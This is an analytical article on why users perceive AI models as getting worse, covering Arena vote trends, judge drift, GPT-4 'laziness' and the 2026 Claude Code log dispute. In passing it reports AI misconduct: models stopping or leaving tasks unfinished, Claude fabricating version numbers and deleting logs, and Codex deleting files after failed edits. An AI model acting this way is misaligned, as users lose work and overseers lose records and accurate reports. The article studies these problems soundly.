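The rates are equal, but 90 more people left the new version. If the update caused some people to leave and no one to stay, about 810 of the old version's 900 active users would have stayed with either version, and the other 90 would have left if given the new one. For a yes-or-no outcome, *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) describes the extreme cases, in which all or none of the extra people had the outcome. If all 90 had a refusal, the old version's rate among the other 810 was 90/810, or 11.1%. If none did, it was 180/810, or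 22.2%. The update's effect on people who would stay either way is therefore between −2.2 and +8.9 points, before allowing for chance.

That range is wide, and it is valid only if monotonicity holds. Monotonicity would fail if a more cautious model drove away security researchers but kept schools that would otherwise have left. In a simulated example in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023), the true effect on people who would stay either way was zero, but a violation of monotonicity produced bounds of 0.02 to 1.46. The basic method also requires random assignment. *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection* (2024) derives similar bounds for difference-in-differences, which suits deployment data better.

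### Users who adapt

People who stay may write different requests once they learn how a new version responds. In the earlier image-generation experiment, people using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people using DALL-E 2 did, and the gap grew with each attempt.

Jahani and colleagues also ran the prompts written for DALL-E 3 on the older model. The longer prompts hardly helped there.

| Gain in similarity to the target image, compared with DALL-E 2 and its own users' prompts | Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Prompts written for DALL-E 3 |
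|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0020 (not significant) |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 | 0.0164 |

The split between model and users therefore depends on which prompts the analyst replays, just as the split of refusals depends on the mix. Switching models adds 0.0084 (51% of the total gain) with the old prompts and 0.0144 (88%) with the new ones. A provider that replays only requests from after an update tests the old version on requests people wrote for the new one, so it should replay requests from both periods.

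Replay can also help measure how quickly people adapt. If a provider runs each week's requests through one fixed version of the model, any trend in the results must come from the requests. A steady fall in refusals might mean people have learned to explain what they need, although they may also have stopped asking for some things.

### How quickly tasks change

Sessions recorded a few months apart can involve very different work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier assigned each session to one main activity.

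| Measure | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions spent fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Sessions spent operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it | 14% | 21% |
| Sessions spent writing documents or analysing data | About 10% | About 20% |
| Estimated value of the average session | Baseline | 27% higher |

The share of use that went to fixing broken code fell by more than two percentage points a month. The estimated value comes from comparisons with freelance job postings, and Anthropic considers it too coarse to read as dollar amounts. Use of the Claude chatbot changed at a similar pace. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Winter holidays explain part of the fall in coursework, and an increase in sign-ups brought in more casual users.

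Such shifts can affect measures of quality. In the Claude Code study, 15% of sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success, which required hard evidence such as passing tests. The figure was 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. If 10% of all sessions shifted from these users to novices, the overall rate would fall by 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points without any change in Claude.

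Better models may have caused some of the shift. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during those months, and people may have spent less time fixing code because Claude wrote fewer bugs. They may also have trusted it with more kinds of work. But managers, salespeople and lawyers were the fastest-growing groups outside software, and they may have brought different tasks. An analyst can't separate these explanations using the monthly shares, so holding the tasks fixed may remove part of the new models' effect from the estimate.

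A change in the model could also change users' expertise ratings. The classifier bases these ratings on how precisely people give instructions, what they ask Claude to check, and whether they correct Claude or Claude corrects them. A better model would make fewer mistakes for experts to correct, which could lower their ratings. Controlling for rated expertise is therefore risky when comparing two models, though it is reasonable when comparing people who use the same model.

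### The Codex investigation of October 2025

When people complained that Codex had got worse, OpenAI had to consider both its users and its own systems as possible causes. Public complaints rose around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15, 2025, although the company's main product metrics showed no obvious problem. According to Tibo, a dedicated group spent a week proposing causes and testing them one at a time.

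The company first made its systems easier to investigate. Employees switched to the same set-up as customers, and engineers removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off). A new feedback command let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

The group also trained models to predict hourly user retention from features such as the model being used, the Codex version, the operating system, the time of day, the server cluster, the hardware and the user's plan. It ran separate evaluations on every type of hardware, which showed slightly worse performance on some older machines. The retention models gave some support to this finding, and OpenAI removed the machines.

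| What OpenAI examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| Codex software versions from 0.40 onwards | No decline; version 0.45 performed equally well with about 10% fewer tokens |
| Two months of prompt changes, and web search | Neither caused a decline |
| More than 100 code changes to the API and related libraries | Two extra line breaks near the tool descriptions, with no effect on performance |
| Response times | Faster over time, although the model sometimes retried tasks with ever longer time limits |
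| File editing | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted a file and created it again, which was risky if something interrupted it |
| Constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model can choose | A bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence, in less than 0.25% of sessions |
| Compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary | More sessions used it, and performance fell with each use in a session |
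| Users' set-ups | More external tools over time, while the length of sessions stayed fairly steady |

OpenAI attributed the complaints to a combination of smaller faults and changes in how people used Codex, and found no single large cause. Its own new features had encouraged some of the changes in use.

The retention models helped identify possible causes, but how well they can establish causation depends on the feature. Users don't normally choose which machine handles their request, so if load balancing assigns similar requests to old and new hardware at the same hour, a difference in retention is decent evidence that the hardware matters. But users do choose their plan and when to update their software. Enthusiasts may update first and also keep working longer, so a new version could predict high retention without being any better.

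Retention is also an ambiguous measure of quality, because people may stay for another hour to fix a failed task and close the program after a successful one. In the models, the effect of a change that reached everyone at once could easily be mixed up with the effects of anything else that happened that week. The evaluations on each type of hardware were better evidence, because they kept the tasks the same.

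Compaction shows how a product can get worse for its users on average while each part works as it did before. OpenAI did not publish the real shares or failure rates, but suppose that 10% of sessions without compaction fail and 20% of sessions with it fail. If the share of sessions using compaction rises from 10% to 25%, overall failures rise from 11.0% to 12.5%. A decomposition would attribute the whole 1.5-point rise to the mix of sessions, even though compaction is part of the harness and OpenAI could improve it, as it later did.

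## Do complaints and ratings track the model or the people judging it?

Ratings and complaints depend on people's standards as well as on the answers they get. If people come to expect more, an unchanged model's ratings will fall, and an analyst may blame an update. Publicity can increase complaints without any change in the model. Providers also use automated graders, and a new version of the grader can make an unchanged model look different.

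### Harsher votes on unchanged models

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site names the models only after the visitor votes, so a model's reputation should not affect the vote.

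The researchers used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of "frozen" models, meaning dated snapshots and models with a single published set of weights. They excluded 23 aliases. In their account, a voter rejects both answers when

max(q_a, q_b) < r

where q_a and q_b are the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept. If neither model has changed, a rise in rejections means that voters have raised r, that they notice more flaws, or that something else, such as harder prompts, has made the answers worse.

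They estimated the trend with a regression:

B_ipt = a_p + b·t + e_ipt

B_ipt is 1 if vote i on pair p in month t rejected both answers, and 0 otherwise. Each pair has its own constant, a_p (a pair fixed effect), so b measures only how votes on the same two models changed over time. Without these constants, the trend would have been hidden as better models arrived. Across the site, voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from the later month would have scored about 78% against a typical one from the earlier month.

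Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). At that rate, an analyst who compared the three months before an update with the three months after it would find the share about five points higher even if the update had no effect.

The site matched few pairs throughout the period. Voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and half the votes were on pairs matched for about two months or less, so the 15-month trend combines many short, overlapping series. A simpler comparison, limited to the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024, also shows a rise. Rejections increased in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

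Voters' preferences between the two answers were more stable. Among 2024 votes that chose one answer over the other, the stronger model's share changed by 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for the whole period, while rejections rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes and models. Rankings based on preferences therefore seem less vulnerable to changing standards than the share of answers people find acceptable.

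### Voters, prompts, serving and the website

Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated the analysis on many subsets of the votes to test other explanations.

| Votes included or adjustment made | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Same voters, followed for at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |
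| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |

Individual voters became harsher over time, so changes in who voted can't explain the whole rise. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter's next vote harsher, which suggests that standards rise gradually.

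Harder prompts are more difficult to rule out as an explanation. The public data contain difficulty labels but no prompt text, so people could have asked harder questions without the labels changing. Prompts that recurred often would be a better test, but they received too few votes. The estimate from them was 1.61 points a month, with a margin of error that included zero.

The researchers used answer length to check whether providers had changed the system prompts or settings around frozen models. Only eight of 40 models were stable enough for their strictest test. Claude 3 Opus's answers became about 3% shorter each month and Llama 3 70B's about 6% longer, after adjusting for the opponent, prompt length and whether the prompt was in English. Changes in serving or in the prompts could have caused this. Rejections also rose among the eight stable models, so changes that affect answer length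 are unlikely to explain the whole trend.

The website's developers changed the code of the voting page 56 times, 11 of them major. Rejections rose or fell by an average of 1.6 points at the major changes. In a placebo test at 36 dates away from major changes, the average was also 1.6 points, so there is little sign that the redesigns made voters harsher.

An analyst could easily find a false effect in such data. In the placebo test, 14% of the jumps were statistically significant at the 5% level, nearly three times the intended rate. There were also larger jumps, with rejections of frozen pairs rising by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived on the site in May 2024 and by 8.7 points during a surge in traffic that August. A company that updated its own model in either week could have mistaken the jump for an effect of its update.

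The data have other limits. The site identified voters by network address, so two people sharing a connection could look like one voter. The data end in August 2024 and cover only people who chose to compare chatbots. They also can't show whether voters demanded better answers or noticed more flaws.

### Frozen models as a reference

Although the study can't fully explain the rise, an analyst can remove much of it. For each of 18 frequently judged frozen models, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated how votes had changed each month on pairs that did not include the model, then subtracted those changes from the votes on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, and the number of models that seemed to be getting significantly worse from 17 to three.

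This is difference-in-differences with frozen models as the comparison group, and an analyst could correct an updated model's ratings the same way. The analyst doesn't need to know whether the change shared by both groups came from stricter voters, harder prompts or a new page design.

The method requires parallel trends, but harder prompts might hurt an old model more than a new one, and a model that voters already reject almost every time has little room to do worse. The frozen models must also stay available, which is easier to guarantee for models with public weights. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest showing voters saved pairs of prompts and answers as a stricter reference, because then neither the prompts nor the answers can change.

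Analysts should collect ratings of the frozen and updated models at the same times of day and week. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a pinned GPT-4o snapshot the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Its scores had no overall trend, but daily and weekly patterns accounted for about 20% of their variance. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect server load but could not test this, and results from one physics problem cannot establish how large such swings are in general.

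### The "lazy" GPT-4 of late 2023

In late 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving brief answers or leaving tasks for them to finish. On December 8, OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the behaviour "certainly isn't intentional". One user then asked whether people's expectations were rising. The Arena data are consistent with that suggestion, since rejections of frozen pairs were 6.5 points higher that December than in May.

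Another theory was that the model had learned from its training text that people work less in December. Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this by sending GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with either a May or a December date in the system prompt. The 477 answers with the May date averaged 4,298 characters, and the 477 with the December date averaged 4,086, about 5% fewer. A t-test, which compares two averages, gave a p-value below 0.0000003.

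Science Times (2023) quotes the researcher Ian Arawjo, who could not reproduce the result with a sample of 240. Arawjo found that the answer lengths were not normally distributed and concluded that a t-test was invalid. But the test can still be valid with samples of 477, because their averages are usually close to normally distributed even if individual lengths are not, unless a few answers are extremely long.

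The failed replication itself is more persuasive. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters. If the difference were real, a test with 240 answers for each date would detect it about 96% of the time, or about 74% if the 240 were split between the two dates. Lynch also used only one task, so even a reliable difference might not apply to other tasks.

Later research suggests the date can matter, but not in a consistent direction. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only the date in the system prompts of six open models. Between two dates in 2024–2026, a median of 6.6% of test questions switched between right and wrong, but overall accuracy changed by only about two points because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. A user who repeats a question the next day may therefore get a worse answer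 even if the model is unchanged and no worse on average.

OpenAI's statement also did not rule out the November 11 update as the cause. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that some users noticed ChatGPT refusing to complete tasks after Thanksgiving, less than two weeks after that update. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI told users that a problem could affect only some prompts and be hard to detect.

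There is weak evidence that the November version of GPT-4 was lazier. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, from the developers of the coding tool Aider, describes a test of 89 code-reorganising tasks. The November GPT-4 Turbo completed 20%, compared with 26% for the June version of GPT-4, although 28% of the tasks were too long for the older model. The gap is about five tasks, which chance could explain. Asking for edits in a different format raised the scores to 61% and 59% respectively, so the models' apparent laziness depended heavily on the instructions.

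The complaints did lead to a change. On January 25, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a version of GPT-4 Turbo intended to reduce "laziness". Ten days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). However, Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the new model scored lower than the previous version with the better editing format and higher with the older format. Nobody established how much of the original problem came from the November update, the date or users' expectations.

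### How a rumour raises the number of complaints

The number of complaints depends on how many people report problems as well as on how many have them:

complaints = users × share who get a bad answer × share of those who report it

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 2% of them get a bad answer each week. If 0.5% of those 20,000 people report it, the provider gets 100 complaints. If a news story about declining quality then raises the reporting rate to 2%, complaints rise to 400, although the chatbot is no worse. An interrupted time series would show a clear break on the day of the story.

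Publicity can also change what people count as a problem. A user who would have ignored a short answer may report it after reading that the model has become lazy. A popular label can attract unrelated complaints too. Nagpaul's article on the laziness complaints, for example, describes Reddit users who asked ChatGPT for a short summary and got an essay.

Announcing an update draws attention to the model, so a rise in complaints that day is hard to interpret. It could come from the attention or from a change in the model. Complaints that begin after a silent update, before anyone has publicised it, are better evidence of a change. An analyst can also check whether complaints rose about a product that the update did not reach. Asking a random sample of users to rate the answers they receive avoids the bias from who chooses to complain, but publicity can still affect the users' standards.

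### When the grader changes

Many companies use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to score their chatbot's answers. If the judge's provider releases a stricter version, scores will fall that day even if the chatbot's answers are as good as before.

The direction of such a change is hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes in models that graded essays, and all five changed how severe the grades were, with no consistent direction. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed between proposals. A company using that judge could miss a real decline in its chatbot's answers, because good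 and bad ones would get the same score.

The simplest solution is to save the chatbot's old answers and rescore them with the new judge, so that the same version of the judge scores the answers from both periods. Rescoring can change published conclusions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the models in the HELM benchmark with a newer version of Perspective, a frequently retrained service that scores text for toxicity, and found that the models' ranking changed.

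For continuous monitoring, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a fixed set of answers that people have already scored, called anchors. The current judge regularly rescores them. A change in the chatbot can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed. To detect a stricter judge, Li's method keeps a running product:

W_t = W_(t−1) × [1 + λ_t·(g_0 − g_t)]

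Here g_t is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and g_0 is its average at the start. The weight λ_t depends only on earlier results. W starts at 1 and grows if the judge keeps scoring lower than it used to. If the judge has not changed, W has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the company checks. A rolling test at the 5% level has no such guarantee, and in Li's experiments it raised a false alarm in 75% of the series where nothing had changed.

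A separate monitor tracks the chatbot's scores. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or soon after the chatbot's alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. It correctly identified a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash as a change of judge in all 60 runs, and a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120. If the judge and the chatbot change together, the method still reports only a change of judge. After such a report, the company should therefore rescore old and new answers with one version of the judge before concluding that the chatbot is fine.

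The anchors also need to resemble real answers. In Zhang and Yang's study, a new version of Gemma was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the proposals chosen as anchors but only 0.11 stricter on the wider set, where the difference could have been due to chance. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged judge can become less accurate when users start asking for different things. Fixed anchors can't reveal this, so companies also need people to score some recent answers.

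### When complaints are right

Complaints about Claude in 2025 and about Claude Code in 2026 led Anthropic to find real faults. Despite its title, the Arena study does not contradict this, because a model can get worse while its users become harder to please. The study shows that ratings can fall without an update. It does not show that hosted products stayed as good as before, because Chen, Zheng and Zhu excluded the models most likely to change.

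An invented example shows why a company should investigate even if most surges in complaints are false alarms. Suppose that a product has a serious fault in 5% of weeks, and that complaints surge in 80% of those weeks and in 20% of the others. The probability of a fault in a week with a surge is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 17%

Most surges would then have another cause, but a fault would be more than three times as likely as in an average week.

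The content of complaints can help show whether the model is at fault. Users' rising standards could explain a gradual increase in reports that answers seem less intelligent, but not Thai characters in the middle of an English answer or a program that suddenly stops working because the model formats its answers differently. As *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* notes, finding prompts that work reliably takes users a lot of effort, so people who have used the same prompts for months may notice a change that the provider's tests miss.

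## What did the 2026 dispute over Claude Code show about inference from users' logs?

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer, so users who suspect a change can check their own records. On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, AMD's senior director of AI, filed a complaint on GitHub based on thousands of these transcripts. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her view that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering".

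Claude analysed data that the engineer Ben Vanik supplied and wrote the report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). It covers 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1. The files contain 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file) and 17,871 thinking blocks, which hold the reasoning Claude produces before it answers or acts.

| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
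|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Vanik had also written a stop hook, a script that runs when Claude is about to stop working. It searches Claude's last message for phrases such as "should I continue" and tells Claude to keep working if it finds one. The report counts 173 of these violations in the 17 days after March 8 and none before. It concludes that the decline "correlates precisely" with Anthropic's phased removal of Claude's reasoning text from the transcripts between March 5 and 12.

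### What changed between February and April

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw and what their computers stored. He thought two other changes could have affected how long Claude reasoned. The new model, Opus 4.6, had introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model sets the length of its reasoning on each turn instead of using a fixed budget. In early March, Anthropic had also lowered the default effort level from high to medium, which it considered a better balance of quality, speed and cost for most users.

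On April 23, Anthropic confirmed the effort change and also reported a caching bug and a system prompt instruction. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) describes another change in March, to shorter cache lifetimes, and a summary of release notes by paper-clips-net (2026) lists a larger context window that same month.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 30 | The analysed transcripts begin |
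| February 9 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default with Opus 4.6 |
| March 3 or 4 | Default effort falls from high to medium (Cherny and Anthropic give different dates) |
| March 5–12 | Reasoning text disappears from new transcripts in stages |
| March 6–8 | Most new cache entries start to expire after five minutes instead of an hour |
| March 8 | The stop hook records its first violations |
| About March 13 | Opus 4.6 gets a context window of one million tokens by default on several paid plans |
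| March 26 | The caching bug begins |
| April 1 | The analysed transcripts end |
| April 2 | Laurenzo files the complaint |
| April 6–7 | Cherny replies and Anthropic closes the complaint |
| April 7 | Default effort returns to high |
| April 10 | Anthropic fixes the caching bug |
| April 16 | Opus 4.7 and the new system prompt instruction arrive together |
| April 20 | Anthropic removes the instruction |
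| April 23 | Anthropic publishes its account |

Anthropic announced the effort change, although some commentators described all of the changes as secret. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) states that none of them appeared in release notes, but the notes reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* give medium effort as the new default for "Max and Team subscribers". Anthropic also showed users a dialog explaining the change, and most of them kept the new setting. Some users still missed it, including one developer on Hacker News who noticed only when output quality "nosedived" and who lost about a day of work.

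### Did hiding the reasoning reduce it?

From March 12, the transcripts contained no reasoning text. An analyst who measured the stored text would have concluded that Claude had stopped thinking, even if it had not. Cherny suspected that Claude had made this mistake when it analysed the logs.

The report's main estimate included reasoning whose text was hidden, because it inferred the length of that reasoning from the signature attached to each thinking block. McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* explains that the signature contains Claude's reasoning in encrypted form. Any readable text is only a summary. In 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and readable text, their lengths correlated at 0.971, with roughly 0.38 characters of text per character of signature. The report used this ratio to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning.

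| Period | Estimated median length of a thinking block |
|---|---|
| January 30 to February 8 | 2,200 characters |
| Late February | 720 |
| March 1–5 | 560 |
| From March 12, with all text hidden | 600 |

These estimates support Cherny. About 93% of the fall from 2,200 to 600 characters came before March, and blocks were slightly longer after the text disappeared than just before. The "precise" correlation rests on a complaint dated March 8, the day the share of hidden blocks passed 50%. The lower effort default and the shorter cache lifetimes arrived in the same week and fit that date about as well.

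The report also suggests that Anthropic began to ration reasoning when its servers were busy. Before March 8, the median signature was 2.6 times as long in the hour of the day with the longest median as in the hour with the shortest. Afterwards, it was 8.8 times as long, but the hour with the longest median was 1 a.m., which had only 13 blocks. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50 blocks, the later ratio is also 2.6.

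Even the large drop in February may overstate the change. According to AWS documentation, adaptive thinking also turns on interleaved thinking, which lets Claude reason between tool calls. If Claude Code had not used this before, the same amount of reasoning might have been split into more, shorter blocks. For example, a turn with 2,200 characters of reasoning split evenly into three blocks would have a median of about 730 characters per block, close to the late-February figure. The total length of reasoning per prompt would have been a better measure, and it would also have counted turns with no reasoning, which a median over blocks leaves out.

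### Gaps in the logs that look like changes in Claude

The stop hook's jump from zero to 173 is weaker evidence than it appears. Vanik built the hook because Claude had begun to use these phrases, and added each phrase after seeing it cause a problem. The hook could not have fired in early February, before Vanik had a reason to write it. Searching the old transcripts for the final list of phrases would have been a fair test. In March the hook fired a little less than twice per 1,000 tool calls. At that rate, the roughly 16,000 tool calls before February 13 should contain nearly 30 matches, so finding none would have been good evidence of a change.

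The hook's totals also need checking. The published counts add up to 149 by category and 176 by date.

A larger error probably affects the report's cost figures. In them, requests to Anthropic's servers rise from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, an 80-fold increase, and their estimated cost rises from $345 to $42,121. The report attributes a factor of five to ten to the team running more sessions at once, and most of the rest to Claude's mistakes and the resulting corrections. But it also counts 5,608 user prompts in February. A prompt normally needs at least one request, so most of that month's requests must be missing from the logs. With at least 5,608 requests in February, the increase would be at most 21-fold, and it was probably much smaller, because one prompt can lead to dozens of requests.

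The report marks only January's request data as incomplete, and Vanik mentions that Claude had deleted the January logs. Claude Code also deletes old transcripts automatically unless users change a setting. A recent month may therefore appear to have more activity than an older one only because more of its logs survived.

Other writers repeated these numbers without the caveats. Agent Hypervisor presents the rise in cost as the price of "equivalent human effort", and reports that Claude used the word "simplest" 642% more often. That increase was in the user's prompts, where the word appeared about four times before March 8 and 18 times after.

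### Why did Claude read fewer files?

The counts of files read and edited don't depend on the reasoning text, so hiding it could not have distorted them. They support the claim that Claude worked differently for this team in March than in early February. They are much weaker evidence of when the change began and what caused it.

The weekly average of files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 5.2 and then 2.8. It was 2.5 in the week when the effort default changed, and between 1.6 and 2.2 afterwards, so most of the decline came before March. The ratio had also been 21.8 in the first three days of the data, which means it fell by 71% before the date Cherny gives for adaptive thinking, about as much as in the fall from 6.6 to 2.0 on which the report is based. Three days are a small sample, but they suggest that changes in the work alone can change the ratio this much.

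The team's work changed, with one to three sessions running at a time in February and five to ten or more, across ten projects, in March. Writing new code usually requires less reading than repairing old code. The early period is also a small baseline, with about 1,200 edits compared with 15,000 between March 8 and 23.

New projects probably can't explain the whole fall in files read per edit. In February the team worked on two parts of the IREE compiler. Whichever two they were, they accounted for at least 40% of the March requests in the four projects analysed. If edits followed the same pattern and Claude had still read 6.6 files per edit in those two parts, the overall ratio would have been at least 2.6, even if it had read nothing elsewhere, but the actual ratio was 2.0. Claude probably read less per edit in the older projects too, unless the tasks there had changed.

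A lower effort level would produce this kind of behaviour, because effort controls how many files Claude reads and how many steps it takes before it checks back with the user (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). The March default is therefore a plausible cause of the last part of the decline, from about 3.0 files per edit in late February to 2.0. The larger context window could also have contributed, since Claude needs to reread files less when it can keep more of them in memory.

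The main possible causes of the February decline are adaptive thinking, the new model's weights and the team's own work. The first two arrived together, so the team's logs can't be used to separate their effects. Opus 4.5 was still available, however, so the team could have learned more by rerunning old tasks on both models. One Hacker News user tried this with a single task, at high effort on both, and Opus 4.6 took twice as long and produced an unusable plan. One task is weak evidence, but the team's transcripts contained hundreds of suitable tasks.

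### Turns without any reasoning

Cherny first attributed the complaint to the default effort level. A few hours later, Cherny examined five transcripts from another user, who had used high effort every time. Claude had invented a software version number, part of a code-change identifier and a list of packages, all on turns where it had done no reasoning. Turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking was allocating too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested turning it off.

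The finding that some turns had no reasoning even at high effort shows that the effort default was not the only problem. AWS says that Claude "will almost always think" at high effort, so these turns were at least unusual. The transcripts are weaker evidence that the missing reasoning caused the errors. The user had selected them because something went wrong, and Claude itself determined which turns needed no reasoning, so those turns may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

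Users who turned adaptive thinking off came closer to running an experiment, but their reports conflict. One saw a huge improvement, while the user who had supplied the transcripts kept getting poor results and sent Cherny more examples. Anthropic's April 23 account does not mention the problem. Agent Hypervisor suggests that the caching bug may have been the real cause, but the dates fit badly because the user with the transcripts remembered Claude inventing a code-change identifier on March 20, six days before the bug began.

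In the same Hacker News thread, the report's author, posting as "noxa", rejected Cherny's explanation. Noxa wrote that the team had set effort to the maximum and disabled adaptive thinking, and blamed a "silently-introduced limitation of the subscription plan". In noxa's view, Claude had been reasoning at about a tenth of its former depth for a month, though the report's own estimates were a little over a quarter.

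If those settings applied to every session in March, the lower default can't explain the team's experience. But Cherny described maximum effort as a setting for one conversation, and another user complained that users could not control it for subagents, the helper sessions that Claude starts itself. Subagents made 26% of the team's requests in March. Settling the dispute would require knowing which settings each request used, and neither side published that information.

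### Anthropic's account of April 23

In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort had been only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. The company restored the higher default after users objected.

The caching bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the user returned, so there would be less to process. Instead the software deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The repeated deletions also prevented the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

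The company had trouble reproducing the bug because a change in how it displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. If Laurenzo was complaining about that change, hiding the reasoning may have protected her team from the bug. The suppression also means that the display change had some effect on behaviour.

The system prompt instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Users would have struggled to find this drop in their logs. Detecting a fall in success from 70% to 67% with the usual 80% power takes about 3,800 tasks under each prompt, and the instruction lasted only four days. For people who switched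 to Opus 4.7 on April 16, the model and the prompt changed at the same time.

Many people thought the account confirmed the complaints. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" in the harness and that the models were not to blame. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that others complained of feeling "gaslit".

But the account confirms less of Laurenzo's report than it may seem to. The instruction was added two weeks after the analysed transcripts end, and the caching bug overlaps with only their last seven days. The remaining explanation is the default effort setting, which the team says it had overridden. The account does not explain the decline in February.

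The logs also can't show intent. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that users speculated Anthropic had weakened Claude to save money or to free computing power for its Mythos model, which the company denied. *The Claude Code Nerf* points out that the team paid $400 for a month of use that would have cost $42,121 at Amazon's prices. That difference gives Anthropic a motive to limit heavy users, but it isn't evidence that the company did so.

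### What a comparison with API users could have added

Developers can run Claude Code on a subscription or pay per request through the API. They can also use Claude through the API with another company's coding tool. The proposed causes differ in how they would affect these groups.

| Possible cause | Claude Code on a subscription | Claude Code paid through the API | Another tool using the API |
|---|---|---|---|
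| Hidden limit on subscriptions | Decline | No decline | No decline |
| Lower default effort | Decline | Decline only if the new default applied there too | No decline |
| Caching bug | Decline after March 26 | Decline after March 26 | No decline |
| Adaptive thinking | Decline | Decline | Decline only if the tool turns it on |
| Weights of Opus 4.6 | Decline | Decline | Decline after switching to it |
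| The team's own work | Decline for this team only | No decline | No decline |

March logs from a few API customers doing similar work would have been a useful comparison, especially for the claim about subscriptions. One user of a different coding tool, pi.dev, reported the same symptoms even though the tool had barely changed since December. That would be evidence against a fault only in Claude Code, but the user did not say whether they paid by subscription or through the API.

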